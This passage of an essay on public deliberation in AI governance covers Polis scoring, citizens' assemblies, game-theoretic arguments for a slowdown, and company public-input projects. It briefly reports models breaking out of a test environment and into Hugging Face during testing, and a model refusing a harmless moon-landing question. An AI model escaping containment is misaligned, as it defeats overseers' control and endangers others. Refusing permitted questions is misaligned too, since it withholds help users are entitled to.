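| Statement 2 | 95 agree | 10 agree | 70% | 96/102 × 11/52 = 0.20 |

An ordinary poll would show almost equal support for two popular statements. The first has a consensus score more than twice as high because most people in both groups accept it, while four-fifths of the smaller group don't accept the second. Even if all 100 members of the larger group agreed with the second statement, its score would rise only to 0.21.

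Taiwan's government used Polis in 2015 to consult the public about Uber, whose arrival had set its drivers and passengers against the taxi industry. Participants split into two groups over whether to allow the service. As they kept writing statements to win over the other side, they came to agree broadly on points such as insurance, registration and fair treatment of taxis. The government drew on these points for rules it adopted the following year. The method suited this dispute because compromises were possible and a ministry was ready to act on them. Anthropic later used Polis to collect principles from the public for a chatbot.

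The score gives a group of 50 as much influence as a group of 5,000, which protects minorities but also lets a small group veto a statement that nearly everybody else supports. Scores from different consultations aren't comparable, because each extra group multiplies the score by another number below one. If 80% of every group agree, the score is about 0.64 with two groups and 0.41 with four. Vague statements also tend to score well. Nearly everyone can agree that AI should be safe, but that doesn't help an official decide how long a developer should test a model.

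People also choose whether to join a Polis consultation, so it has the same self-selection problem as the GM forms. Fake accounts can also exploit the way Polis multiplies group results. Suppose 50 of them vote alike, all rejecting the first statement, and the software puts them in a third group. That group's result is 1/52, which cuts the statement's score from 0.47 to 0.009. In a simple count, the same 50 votes would cut its support from 73% to 55%, still a majority. Fake accounts could also copy a real group's votes on everything except the one statement their sponsor cares about, which would be much harder to spot.

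## Citizen panels and assemblies, from recombinant DNA to AI

Fake accounts can't flood a citizens' assembly, because the organisers choose residents by lottery, a method called sortition. The organisers also give them time to learn about a question before they vote on it. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, and courts still select jurors this way. An assembly reduces self-selection and unprepared answers, the two main weaknesses of an open consultation, but doesn't eliminate either.

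### From the invitation to the official reply

Organisers usually begin by writing to thousands of randomly chosen households. Volunteers reply with details such as their age, sex, education and postcode. The organisers then hold a second lottery among them, adjusted so that the final group resembles the population on those points. For Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees commissioned in 2019, organisers wrote to 30,000 households and chose 110 members from around 1,750 volunteers. Most assemblies pay their members, since otherwise people who can't afford to give up a weekend unpaid would drop out.

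Members start with a briefing, which advisers with opposing views should have checked. They then question experts, campaigners and people the decision would affect. In the Danish version, the citizens set the main questions and choose the witnesses, according to Involve's *Consensus conference*. Between hearings, members talk in small groups, where facilitators try to stop confident speakers from dominating. They draft recommendations and vote on each. Some assemblies adopt only those that pass a high threshold, such as 80%. If the authority that commissioned the assembly has promised to reply, it then responds to the recommendations.

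### What a larger panel buys

If a group makes up 5% of the population, a randomly chosen panel of 12 has a 54% chance (0.95^12) of including nobody from it. For a panel of 100, the chance is 0.6%.

| Panel size | Chance that a 5% group is missing | Margin of error on an even vote |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | about 28 points |
| 50 | 8% | about 14 points |
| 100 | 0.6% | about 10 points |
| 150 | 0.05% | about 8 points |

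The last column shows how far a panel's vote could plausibly differ from the result if the whole population had gone through the same process. If 55% of a 150-member assembly support a rule, support in the population could be anywhere from 47% to 63%, so officials shouldn't read much into a narrow majority. An 80% vote is much safer evidence that most people would support the rule after the same process.

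These figures assume that everyone accepts the invitation, but very few people do. Suppose 30% of a population distrusts experts, and 1% of these people accept an invitation, compared with 5% of everyone else. Of 20,000 letters, 6,000 go to the distrustful and bring in 60 volunteers, while the other 14,000 bring in 700. The distrustful then make up about 8% of the pool, and balancing it by age, sex and region may barely change that. Climate Assembly UK addressed this by also asking volunteers how worried they were about climate change, then selecting members so that their answers matched a national poll. An assembly on AI should probably do the same, because opinions differ sharply between people who use AI and people who don't.

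### The Cambridge review board

The best-known forerunner of today's assemblies was a review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose members weren't chosen by lottery. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory there for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists move genes from one species into another. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had just issued guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, and Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory in a crowded city. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, an old adversary of the university, called public hearings. The city council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and asked for the review board to be set up.

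In a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had picked its members. He had considered mixing supporters and opponents with neutral residents, but expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He rejected a board of scientists because the dispute had begun among scientists, and few of them had an open mind. So he chose nine residents "from different walks of life", including a nurse, a nun, a structural engineer and a former mayor. The choice wasn't entirely neutral, since one member, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, was aligned with Science for the People, the left-wing group that had helped raise the alarm (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*).

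Sullivan gave the board two months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit*. The board took more than four, and the council extended the moratorium. The members met twice a week and ran the proceedings like a jury, Cambridge Day reports. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Scientists on both sides praised their work.

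On 7 February 1977 the council defeated Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then passed the board's recommendations by 9 votes to 0. Vellucci voted in favour but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city. It also required P3 experiments to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and banned any experiment that the NIH ranked as more dangerous than P3. Institutions had to check whether the organisms they produced resisted common antibiotics, monitor workers for escaped bacteria and report unusual illnesses. Each institution's safety committee needed a community member, and a new city committee could inspect the sites. Violators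 faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure.

Some scientists resented it. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained to his university that the city had forbidden work that was legal under the NIH's rules. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) offers the board as a model for AI and credits its clear rules with making Cambridge the home of the biotechnology industry. Scheffler's history partly supports the claim about the industry. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge's strict rules to the uncertainty of towns that had none. A rival firm, the Genetics Institute, gave up on neighbouring Somerville after 200 alarmed residents came to a meeting. But Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, so the industry might well have grown there anyway.

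The city accidentally repealed the rules in 1978 while passing another ordinance, and by 1979 the oversight committee had too few members left to enforce anything. A letter of inquiry from Biogen revealed the mistake. The council passed a revised ordinance in 1981 with a separate process for industrial production. The committee still exists, and Scheffler counts 90 local regulations on recombinant DNA in the Boston area by 2024.

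A similar board for AI would lack two of Cambridge's advantages. The board started from detailed safety levels that scientists had already written, and it only had to answer whether the research might harm public health in the city. It set wider philosophical questions aside. Harvard also needed the city's permission to build, whereas a city can't stop a developer from training a model elsewhere. The narrow question also had a drawback. George Church, a geneticist who worked on the research at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse, which is one of the main worries about AI.

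### Denmark's consensus conferences

Denmark made lay panels routine. Its parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986, and the board adapted an American procedure in which medical experts met to agree on the value of a treatment. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) describes how the Danes replaced the experts with ordinary citizens. According to *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a panel of 12 to 16 people spent two weekends studying the subject, questioned experts in public and wrote a statement that every panel member could accept.

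For its early panels, the board advertised in newspapers, asked volunteers to explain why they wanted to take part, and picked about 15 with varied backgrounds and no special interest in the topic, according to the Context Institute. It later invited a random sample of 2,000 people, Participedia reports. Even a panel of 15 chosen purely at random has a 46% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. The small size made agreement possible, but nobody could treat the panel's view as a measure of Danish opinion.

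Several conferences preceded changes in policy. After a 1987 panel on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament decided not to fund genetic engineering of animals in a research programme. After a 1989 conference on irradiated food, it adopted a policy against food irradiation except for dry spices. Another panel strongly opposed blood tests for job applicants, and parliament banned them as a condition of employment in 1992, partly because of the conference, according to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*.

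Most conferences had less effect. Heierbacher cites a study in which 75% of Danish MPs knew about the conferences, but only 13% of those, or about one MP in ten overall, thought the conferences sometimes led to parliamentary debates or initiatives. The board's reports often arrived years before parliament took up a subject or a few months after it had decided. In 1999 a panel on genetically modified food asked for strict regulation rather than a ban, and Participedia has no record of how the government used its advice. The government dissolved the public board in 2011, and a private foundation carries on its work.

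Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed MPs and concluded that citizens' participation should help representative bodies rather than replace them. Consistent with this, the panels had the clearest results when parliament was about to decide anyway and the question was fairly simple. Panels also depended on whoever briefed them. At a 1995 conference on gene therapy, experts told the members that patents could not cover medical treatments. A lay panel can check a claim like that only if the organisers have invited someone who might dispute it.

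### Britain's decision on mitochondrial donation

Britain combined a lay panel with other methods to consider whether to allow mitochondrial donation, a question that was partly scientific and partly moral. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in it can cause fatal diseases. Doctors can keep a child from inheriting these faults by moving the parents' main genetic material into an egg or embryo with a donor's healthy mitochondria, so the child inherits a tiny amount of DNA from a third person. The law didn't allow clinics to use such embryos, but from 2008 ministers could change that with Parliament's approval.

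In January 2012 the government asked the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to find out what the public thought. The regulator recruited people in three cities for workshops, with each group meeting twice, and commissioned a national survey of about 1,000 people. It also held open meetings, spoke to affected patients and published a questionnaire that anyone could answer. People in the workshops broadly supported the techniques for families at risk of serious disease, as long as they were safe enough and properly regulated. Most of the 1,836 people who answered the open questionnaire opposed them.

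The regulator gave more weight to the workshops and the survey, and in March 2013 it told ministers that there was broad support. Opponents accused it of playing down the unfavourable responses to its questionnaire. Their complaint had some merit, because the regulator had invited those responses, but the respondents were self-selected, like those who filled in the forms in the GM crops debate. Most responses were again negative in 2014, when 1,152 of 1,857 opposed the draft rules. The House of Commons approved the rules in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births.

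Scientific panels assessed safety separately, so the workshops didn't have to judge whether the techniques worked. The workshops' main effect was probably to reassure ministers that a law would not provoke a public backlash. The regulator also advised ministers to require case-by-case approval and to give the child no right to learn who the donor was, and Parliament kept both provisions. But patients and researchers had been pressing for the change for years, so it might have happened without any public exercise.

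### Whether discussion changes minds

Researchers have tested how discussion affects opinions, mostly through deliberative polling. They survey a random sample, bring some of those people together for a few days of briefing and discussion, then ask the same questions again. In the first such poll, about 300 people met in Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. Between 1996 and 1998, Texas electricity companies ran eight deliberative polls on how to meet demand. On average, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and in 1999 the legislature required companies to add renewable capacity.

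In the strongest test so far, James Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to a hotel near Dallas for four days in 2019 and surveyed a control group of 844 who stayed at home. Support for the most partisan ideas fell in both parties. Republican support for reducing the number of refugees fell from 66% to 34%, and Democratic support for giving each baby a government-funded savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. The researchers found differences in voting between the two groups a year later, but people willing to travel to an event like this may be unusually open to persuasion.

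Discussion can also make people more extreme. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put about 60 Coloradans into small groups, either all from liberal Boulder or all from conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Most groups became more united, and their views moved further from those of the other city's groups. These groups had no balanced briefing or facilitator. Finnish researchers later provided both to like-minded groups discussing immigration. Those groups did not polarise, and people who began hostile to immigration became more tolerant of it. This suggests that briefing and facilitation matter at least as much as the choice of members.

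Ireland offers a rare comparison between an assembly and the voters. In April 2017, 87% of the members who voted in the Irish Citizens' Assembly wanted to remove or change the constitutional ban on abortion. In the referendum a year later, 66% of voters chose to repeal it. The assembly and the public favored the same side, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Members may have changed their minds after hearing evidence that most voters never heard, or people who agreed to join may have been more liberal from the start.

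Critics also worry about dropout. The organisers of the G1000, a one-day citizens' summit in Brussels in 2011, planned for 1,000 participants, but 704 came. Such absences undo some of the balancing, particularly if the missing people are those who feel least at home in such meetings. Longer assemblies that pay their members often keep more of them, and almost everyone stayed for all of Climate Assembly UK.

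Steering by organisers, who write the question and usually choose most of the witnesses, is harder to detect. When France and Switzerland copied the Danish conferences in 1998, how the issue was first framed largely determined how democratic each conference was, according to *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France*. But organisers don't always get the answer they want. In 2016 the government of South Australia, which was interested in storing other countries' nuclear waste for money, convened a jury of about 350 citizens to consider the idea. Two-thirds rejected it under any circumstances, and the government dropped it the next year.

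Governments can also ignore an assembly. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member Citizens' Convention for Climate "without a filter". The members later rated the government's uptake of their 149 proposals at an average of 3.3 out of 10. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported better results in 2020, finding that authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of cases. But it could find data on only 55 of nearly 300 exercises, and governments are more likely to keep records of the advice they followed.

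### Assemblies on AI so far

In Belgium, 60 residents chosen by lot spent three weekends between February and April 2024 discussing AI for the government, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU's council of ministers. Negotiators had already settled the text of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could influence only what came afterwards.

Taiwan's digital ministry chose a narrower problem, fraudulent online advertisements featuring deepfaked celebrities. In March 2024 it sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. About 450 volunteers, selected to resemble the population, met online in groups of around ten. They supported making platforms verify who pays for advertisements and holding platforms liable if they fail to act. In July parliament passed an anti-fraud law with similar duties. This was an unusually easy case, because the ministry was ready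 to legislate and few voters were likely to oppose action against fraud, but it shows that an assembly can work quickly on a specific question.

Over three months, about 150 randomly chosen citizens from all 27 EU countries drew up 23 recommendations for the European Commission on strengthening democracy, The Brussels Times reported. Their three sessions covered AI along with many other topics, including media literacy, inequality and crisis preparedness. The recommendations on technology concerned reliable information and safer online spaces, not the testing of frontier models. The Commission made a weak commitment, saying the recommendations would inform its work on "democratic resilience".

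Other exercises have focused on AI in everyday use. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) complained that small groups inside companies set the rules for AI behaviour out of public view. Siu's laboratory at Stanford has since convened forums on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or booking on a person's behalf. Working with companies including Meta and PayPal, it brought together about 500 people in the United States and India in late 2025. Participants were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wanted people to stay in control of sensitive ones. Rose also lists a civic assembly in Snohomish, Washington, and panels in Utah among American efforts on AI.

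Canada's earlier assemblies on online speech recommended a digital regulator and an ombudsperson, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. A government bill to create similar bodies reached parliament in 2024 but lapsed when the session ended in January 2025.

None of these assemblies decided how much testing a frontier model needs or when a developer should stop. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) helps explain which parts of that job would suit an assembly. Investigating why a model broke out of its test environment takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information, so it belongs with experts. An assembly can decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether officials kept to those limits.

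### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal would put the pace of AI development before an assembly. Landemore and Tang had argued since 2023 for choosing citizens at random to govern AI. After the heads of the leading developers endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Tang, argued that the companies could not slow down by agreement alone. Each company fears its rivals, and each of the two leading governments fears the other. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

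Landemore compares both races to a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter settles for the hare only after losing faith in the others. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

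The argument is easier to test with invented numbers. Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows what the first one gains.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First developer slows down | 4 | 0 |
| First developer races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the first developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will slow down. Slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is therefore better only if *p* is above two-thirds. The developer doesn't have to be forced to slow down, but it needs good reason to trust its rival.

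Trust is harder to achieve in a larger group. Suppose one defector among five developers can ruin the slowdown, as in Rousseau's story. If each developer thinks every other one is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four rivals do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just under the two-thirds each developer needs to hold back, so all five race even though they nearly trust one another and would all prefer to slow down.

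This makes Landemore's case for assurance persuasive if the race is a stag hunt. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. That is the prisoner's dilemma, in which trust doesn't help and only penalties or rewards can change the outcome. Landemore says a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks the danger is small and the military advantage large would disagree, and it would act on its own view of the payoffs.

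The chief executives' public support for a slowdown doesn't prove that they would slow down themselves. In the table, a developer that intends to race gains 3 if its rival slows down and 2 if it doesn't, so it would also urge everyone else to slow down. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait or the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

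Landemore argues that assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. If developers invite the evaluators and write the thresholds, the evaluations can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore thinks an assembly that represented humanity and answered to neither companies nor governments could do better. But its members couldn't inspect a data centre or tell whether a training run had stopped. They would rely on inspectors, and a sceptical government would ask who chose them. So an assembly is better placed to set the thresholds than to certify that anyone has met them.

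The membership would also cause trouble. An assembly of 100 people in proportion to the world's population would have about 17 members from China, 18 from India and four from the United States. American politicians would be unlikely to let that group decide how fast American companies develop AI. They would also doubt whether members who live under a government that punishes dissent could vote freely, which weakens the case that everyone would trust the assembly. A modest precedent is the Global Assembly of 2021, whose 100 members, chosen through a lottery of places weighted by population, discussed the climate crisis around the UN summit in Glasgow. It showed that organisers can recruit and run such a body across dozens of languages, but no government had to act on its declaration.

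Landemore admits that time is another problem. Her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposes three stages. The first would use AI models to interview huge numbers of people around the world and draft a statement of principles within months. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, national assemblies would feed into a global one, with the UN as its natural convener. The resulting statement would not be legally binding, but critics could hold governments to it, as they do with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often break.

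This plan depends on AI companies to run the first stage, because only they can reach a billion people quickly. Landemore acknowledges that models often reflect more extreme values than the public's and understate differences between cultures, and she wants human deliberation to correct the draft. But if time is short, only the first stage, which is the most open to bias, is likely to be finished. Relying on the companies is also in tension with the September argument for an assembly independent of the companies being slowed down.

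### A citizens' track at the United Nations

A more modest plan would attach citizens' deliberation to an existing forum, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Campaigners want a permanent Citizens' Track alongside it, modelled on a climate track launched at the COP30 summit in Brazil in 2025. They presented the idea in Geneva in April, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026).

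*A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) describes a structure in which communities hold their own assemblies, informed by good evidence, and the results feed into deliberation across borders. The campaign's supporters include groups in India and Uganda as well as Europe, so it could reach people whom frontier developers and their governments rarely hear from. As of September, its organisers were still designing a toolkit for the local assemblies, according to the Citizens' Track on AI.

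Local groups that volunteer to host an assembly will tend to attract people who already care about AI, so even hundreds of these meetings together would not be representative unless each host chose participants by lot. The Dialogue also can't make rules. Its co-chairs' summary lists common themes such as capacity, human rights and cooperation, so even a perfect assembly would only be advising an advisory meeting. The track could still help set the agenda and show governments which concerns people share across countries.

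### A council to choose model constitutions

Developers increasingly train AI models to follow a written statement of values and rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans from across the country, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The council would choose three constitutions, and only models trained on one of them would qualify for federal contracts.

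Developers, research organisations and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures could submit drafts to the council, which would not write any itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would check the drafts for gaps and risks but would have no vote. It could call the council back if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. A developer could ignore the process if it gave up federal sales, but Frazier expects few to do so and thinks large private customers would adopt the same standard.

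This design answers several objections to assemblies. The members would have a defined task and more training than almost any previous panel, and their decision would take effect through ordinary purchasing. Lay people can also realistically choose among complete drafts, much as jurors choose between two accounts of a case without investigating it themselves. But experts in government and industry would write the training material, and developers, who can afford to polish their drafts, would probably supply the strongest candidates, so the council might end up choosing only among options the industry already prefers.

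The bigger limit is on safety, because the council could decide whether a chatbot should refuse certain requests, but not how securely a company must contain a model during training. A constitution describes how a model ought to behave, and Frazier relies on developers' growing ability to make models follow one. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so while their developer was testing them, before any customer had bought them, so a purchasing rule would not have applied.

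Federal purchasing already influences the output of language models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and free of ideological bias, and left his officials to decide what that meant. Under Frazier's proposal, a council of people chosen by lot would decide instead of political appointees. Congress would probably have to write the council into law, because a later president could cancel one created only by executive order.

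## Public input run by AI companies

An AI company can give the public a say without a law requiring it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all asked ordinary people how AI should behave, and each then decided what to do with the answers. A company can use the answers to revise the principles it trains a model on, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It can also use them to change its rules for customers or a product's features, or report them without changing anything.

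### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, let about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for an experimental chatbot. The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model to follow written principles. The model produces two responses to a prompt, a second model picks the one that better fits a principle, and training steers the first model towards that kind of response. Until then Anthropic's staff had chosen the principles, borrowing from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

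Huang, Liao and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the 1,002 participants roughly matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in trial runs had submitted off-topic statements. The organisers thought this screening would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT never talk about it, so the screening probably left out a large part of the public.

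Participants used the Polis software, starting with 21 example statements. Each had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275. It also removed some proposals that could not be implemented through training, such as "The AI should report illegal activity" and a call to keep AI from people with criminal records. Some participants evidently wanted rules about who may use AI and what should happen when someone misuses it, but the process covered only rules about how a chatbot responds.

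The votes divided people into two groups, and the organisers ranked the statements by Polis's consensus score, which is higher when both groups agree. They worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, matching the number in Anthropic's own constitution because they weren't sure the training would work with a very different document. The cut-off was a score of 0.723, which a statement gets if about 85% of each group agrees with it. This excluded contested ideas, such as a statement that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare.

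*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. This objection is only partly fair, since either group could block a statement the other liked. A bigger problem is that the process could not settle disagreements. Any rule on how much risk to accept in return for faster progress would probably have divided the participants and been blocked too.

The organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the grader, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's 2023 account, says the team was unsure whether merging duplicates was right, because keeping them would have better reflected majority opinion. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access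 for disabled people, and more often told the model what to do than what to avoid.

Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions and compared them. The last two rows of the table come from people who talked to pairs of models and chose the better response.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
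| School maths test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

A 22-point lead on this scale means winning about 53 comparisons in 100. Huang and colleagues call the difference barely statistically significant and label the measure inconsistently, so the lead is weak evidence that Anthropic's constitution produced a safer chatbot. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, particularly on disability. The models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

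The models' behaviour depended on engineers' choices as well as the principles. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses, until Anthropic gave its harmlessness data less weight. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts, and later thought this was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. Nobody directly measured how well either model followed its constitution.

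### What Anthropic did next

The experiment had a small effect on Claude, Anthropic's main model. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In January 2026 it published a much longer version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models among its authors. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including legal scholars, a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic has been open that its constitution does not come from the people it governs.

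Amanda Askell, its lead author, told W Magazine in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that she hoped to widen the circle "as far as you can", first to the major religious and political groups in the United States and then to other countries. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a first round of talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company chose whom to invite, so the talks were closer to expert advice than to public input.

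Anthropic has also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users, far more people than any assembly could hold, what they wanted from AI and what they feared. According to Landemore, it reached people in 159 countries within a week. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says that research of this kind leads to changes in Claude's behaviour. But everyone interviewed already used Claude, and Gallup found that young Americans who use AI daily are far less angry about it than those who never do. Even a very large study of Claude users would miss most people who object to AI strongly enough to avoid it.

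### OpenAI's grants and Model Spec

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each to design methods for public input, choosing them from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One team produced policies for AI assistants, including one on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported. But in every session a small group objected strongly to any restriction on what an assistant could answer, and was outvoted. Other teams found that opinions could change from day to day and that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done.

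OpenAI then set up its own team to build public input into its models. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Model Spec reflects people's preferences, because the model had already learned from human preference data and might have matched theirs without the Model Spec. The rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

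Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, sometimes with a model's help. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered dangers that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as a permissive rule allowing mass manipulation. That was reasonable, since participants had judged one prompt at a time. But the reviewers also considered product changes already under way, and outsiders can't tell how much those affected the decisions.

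OpenAI published the data and explained which kinds of change it had not adopted, so participants got something close to a reasoned answer. It did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of priority. Customers can't override the top-ranked rules, which include the main safety limits, so the public had the least influence over the rules most important to safety.

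OpenAI (2026) listed "democratization" first among the five principles in the policy agenda it published in June. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also names public feedback as an area of investment, but the company does not appear to have published a second public input exercise as large as the one in 2025.

### Meta's forums and Google DeepMind's research

Meta has held the most discussions, with five on the list it updated in March 2026. Its forums use Stanford's deliberative polling method, with participants talking online in groups of eight to ten.

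| Year | Subject | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation | 257 | 5 |
| 2022 | Bullying in virtual reality | nearly 6,500 | 32 |
| 2023 | Principles for chatbots | 1,545 | 4 |
| 2024 | How AI agents should deal with users | 887 | 5 |
| 2025 | Uses of AI agents | 503 | 2 |

Meta chooses the topics for its forums. The 2024 forum asked how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences to users", which assumes that they should. Meta says the results inform its products, but the only concrete example it lists is a tool that detects abusive speech in virtual worlds and helps mute it.

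Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined the 2025 forum on AI agents, and outside groups checked the briefing for balance, according to *People Shaping AI* by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants were more willing to let agents handle medical and financial tasks if a person had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports this preference, which is precise enough to become a rule, but names no product that now requires such approval. Stanford planned a larger forum for 2026.

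*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects by four companies, including Google. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has mostly treated public discussion as a research subject. It built the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements a divided group can accept, and tested it on thousands of people in Britain. The test questions concerned British public policy, not Google's models, and Google DeepMind does not appear to have asked the public to help write the rules for Gemini, its main model.

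### Safety decisions stay inside the companies

No frontier developer is known to have let the public decide a safety question such as a release, a pause or a risk threshold. None of Meta's forums covered these subjects, and OpenAI's 2025 study covered only how a model should respond. Huang and colleagues state that their method does not address a company's governance decisions, and they worry that it might distract from them.

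According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's safety policy gives a veto over major steps to the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and a trust that helps choose the board. Some independent evaluators now work inside AI companies, but they don't represent the public and can't stop a release.

AI executives are already making judgements about risk. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are creating a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing before release and incident reports. It is modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. A federal agency oversees the brokers' body, but Austin points out that no agency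 would oversee the AI one.

In 2009 Facebook, now Meta, promised to obey a user vote on its policies if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing such votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so turnout fell far short of the roughly 300 million needed to make the result binding, and the company abolished the votes.

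### Participation washing

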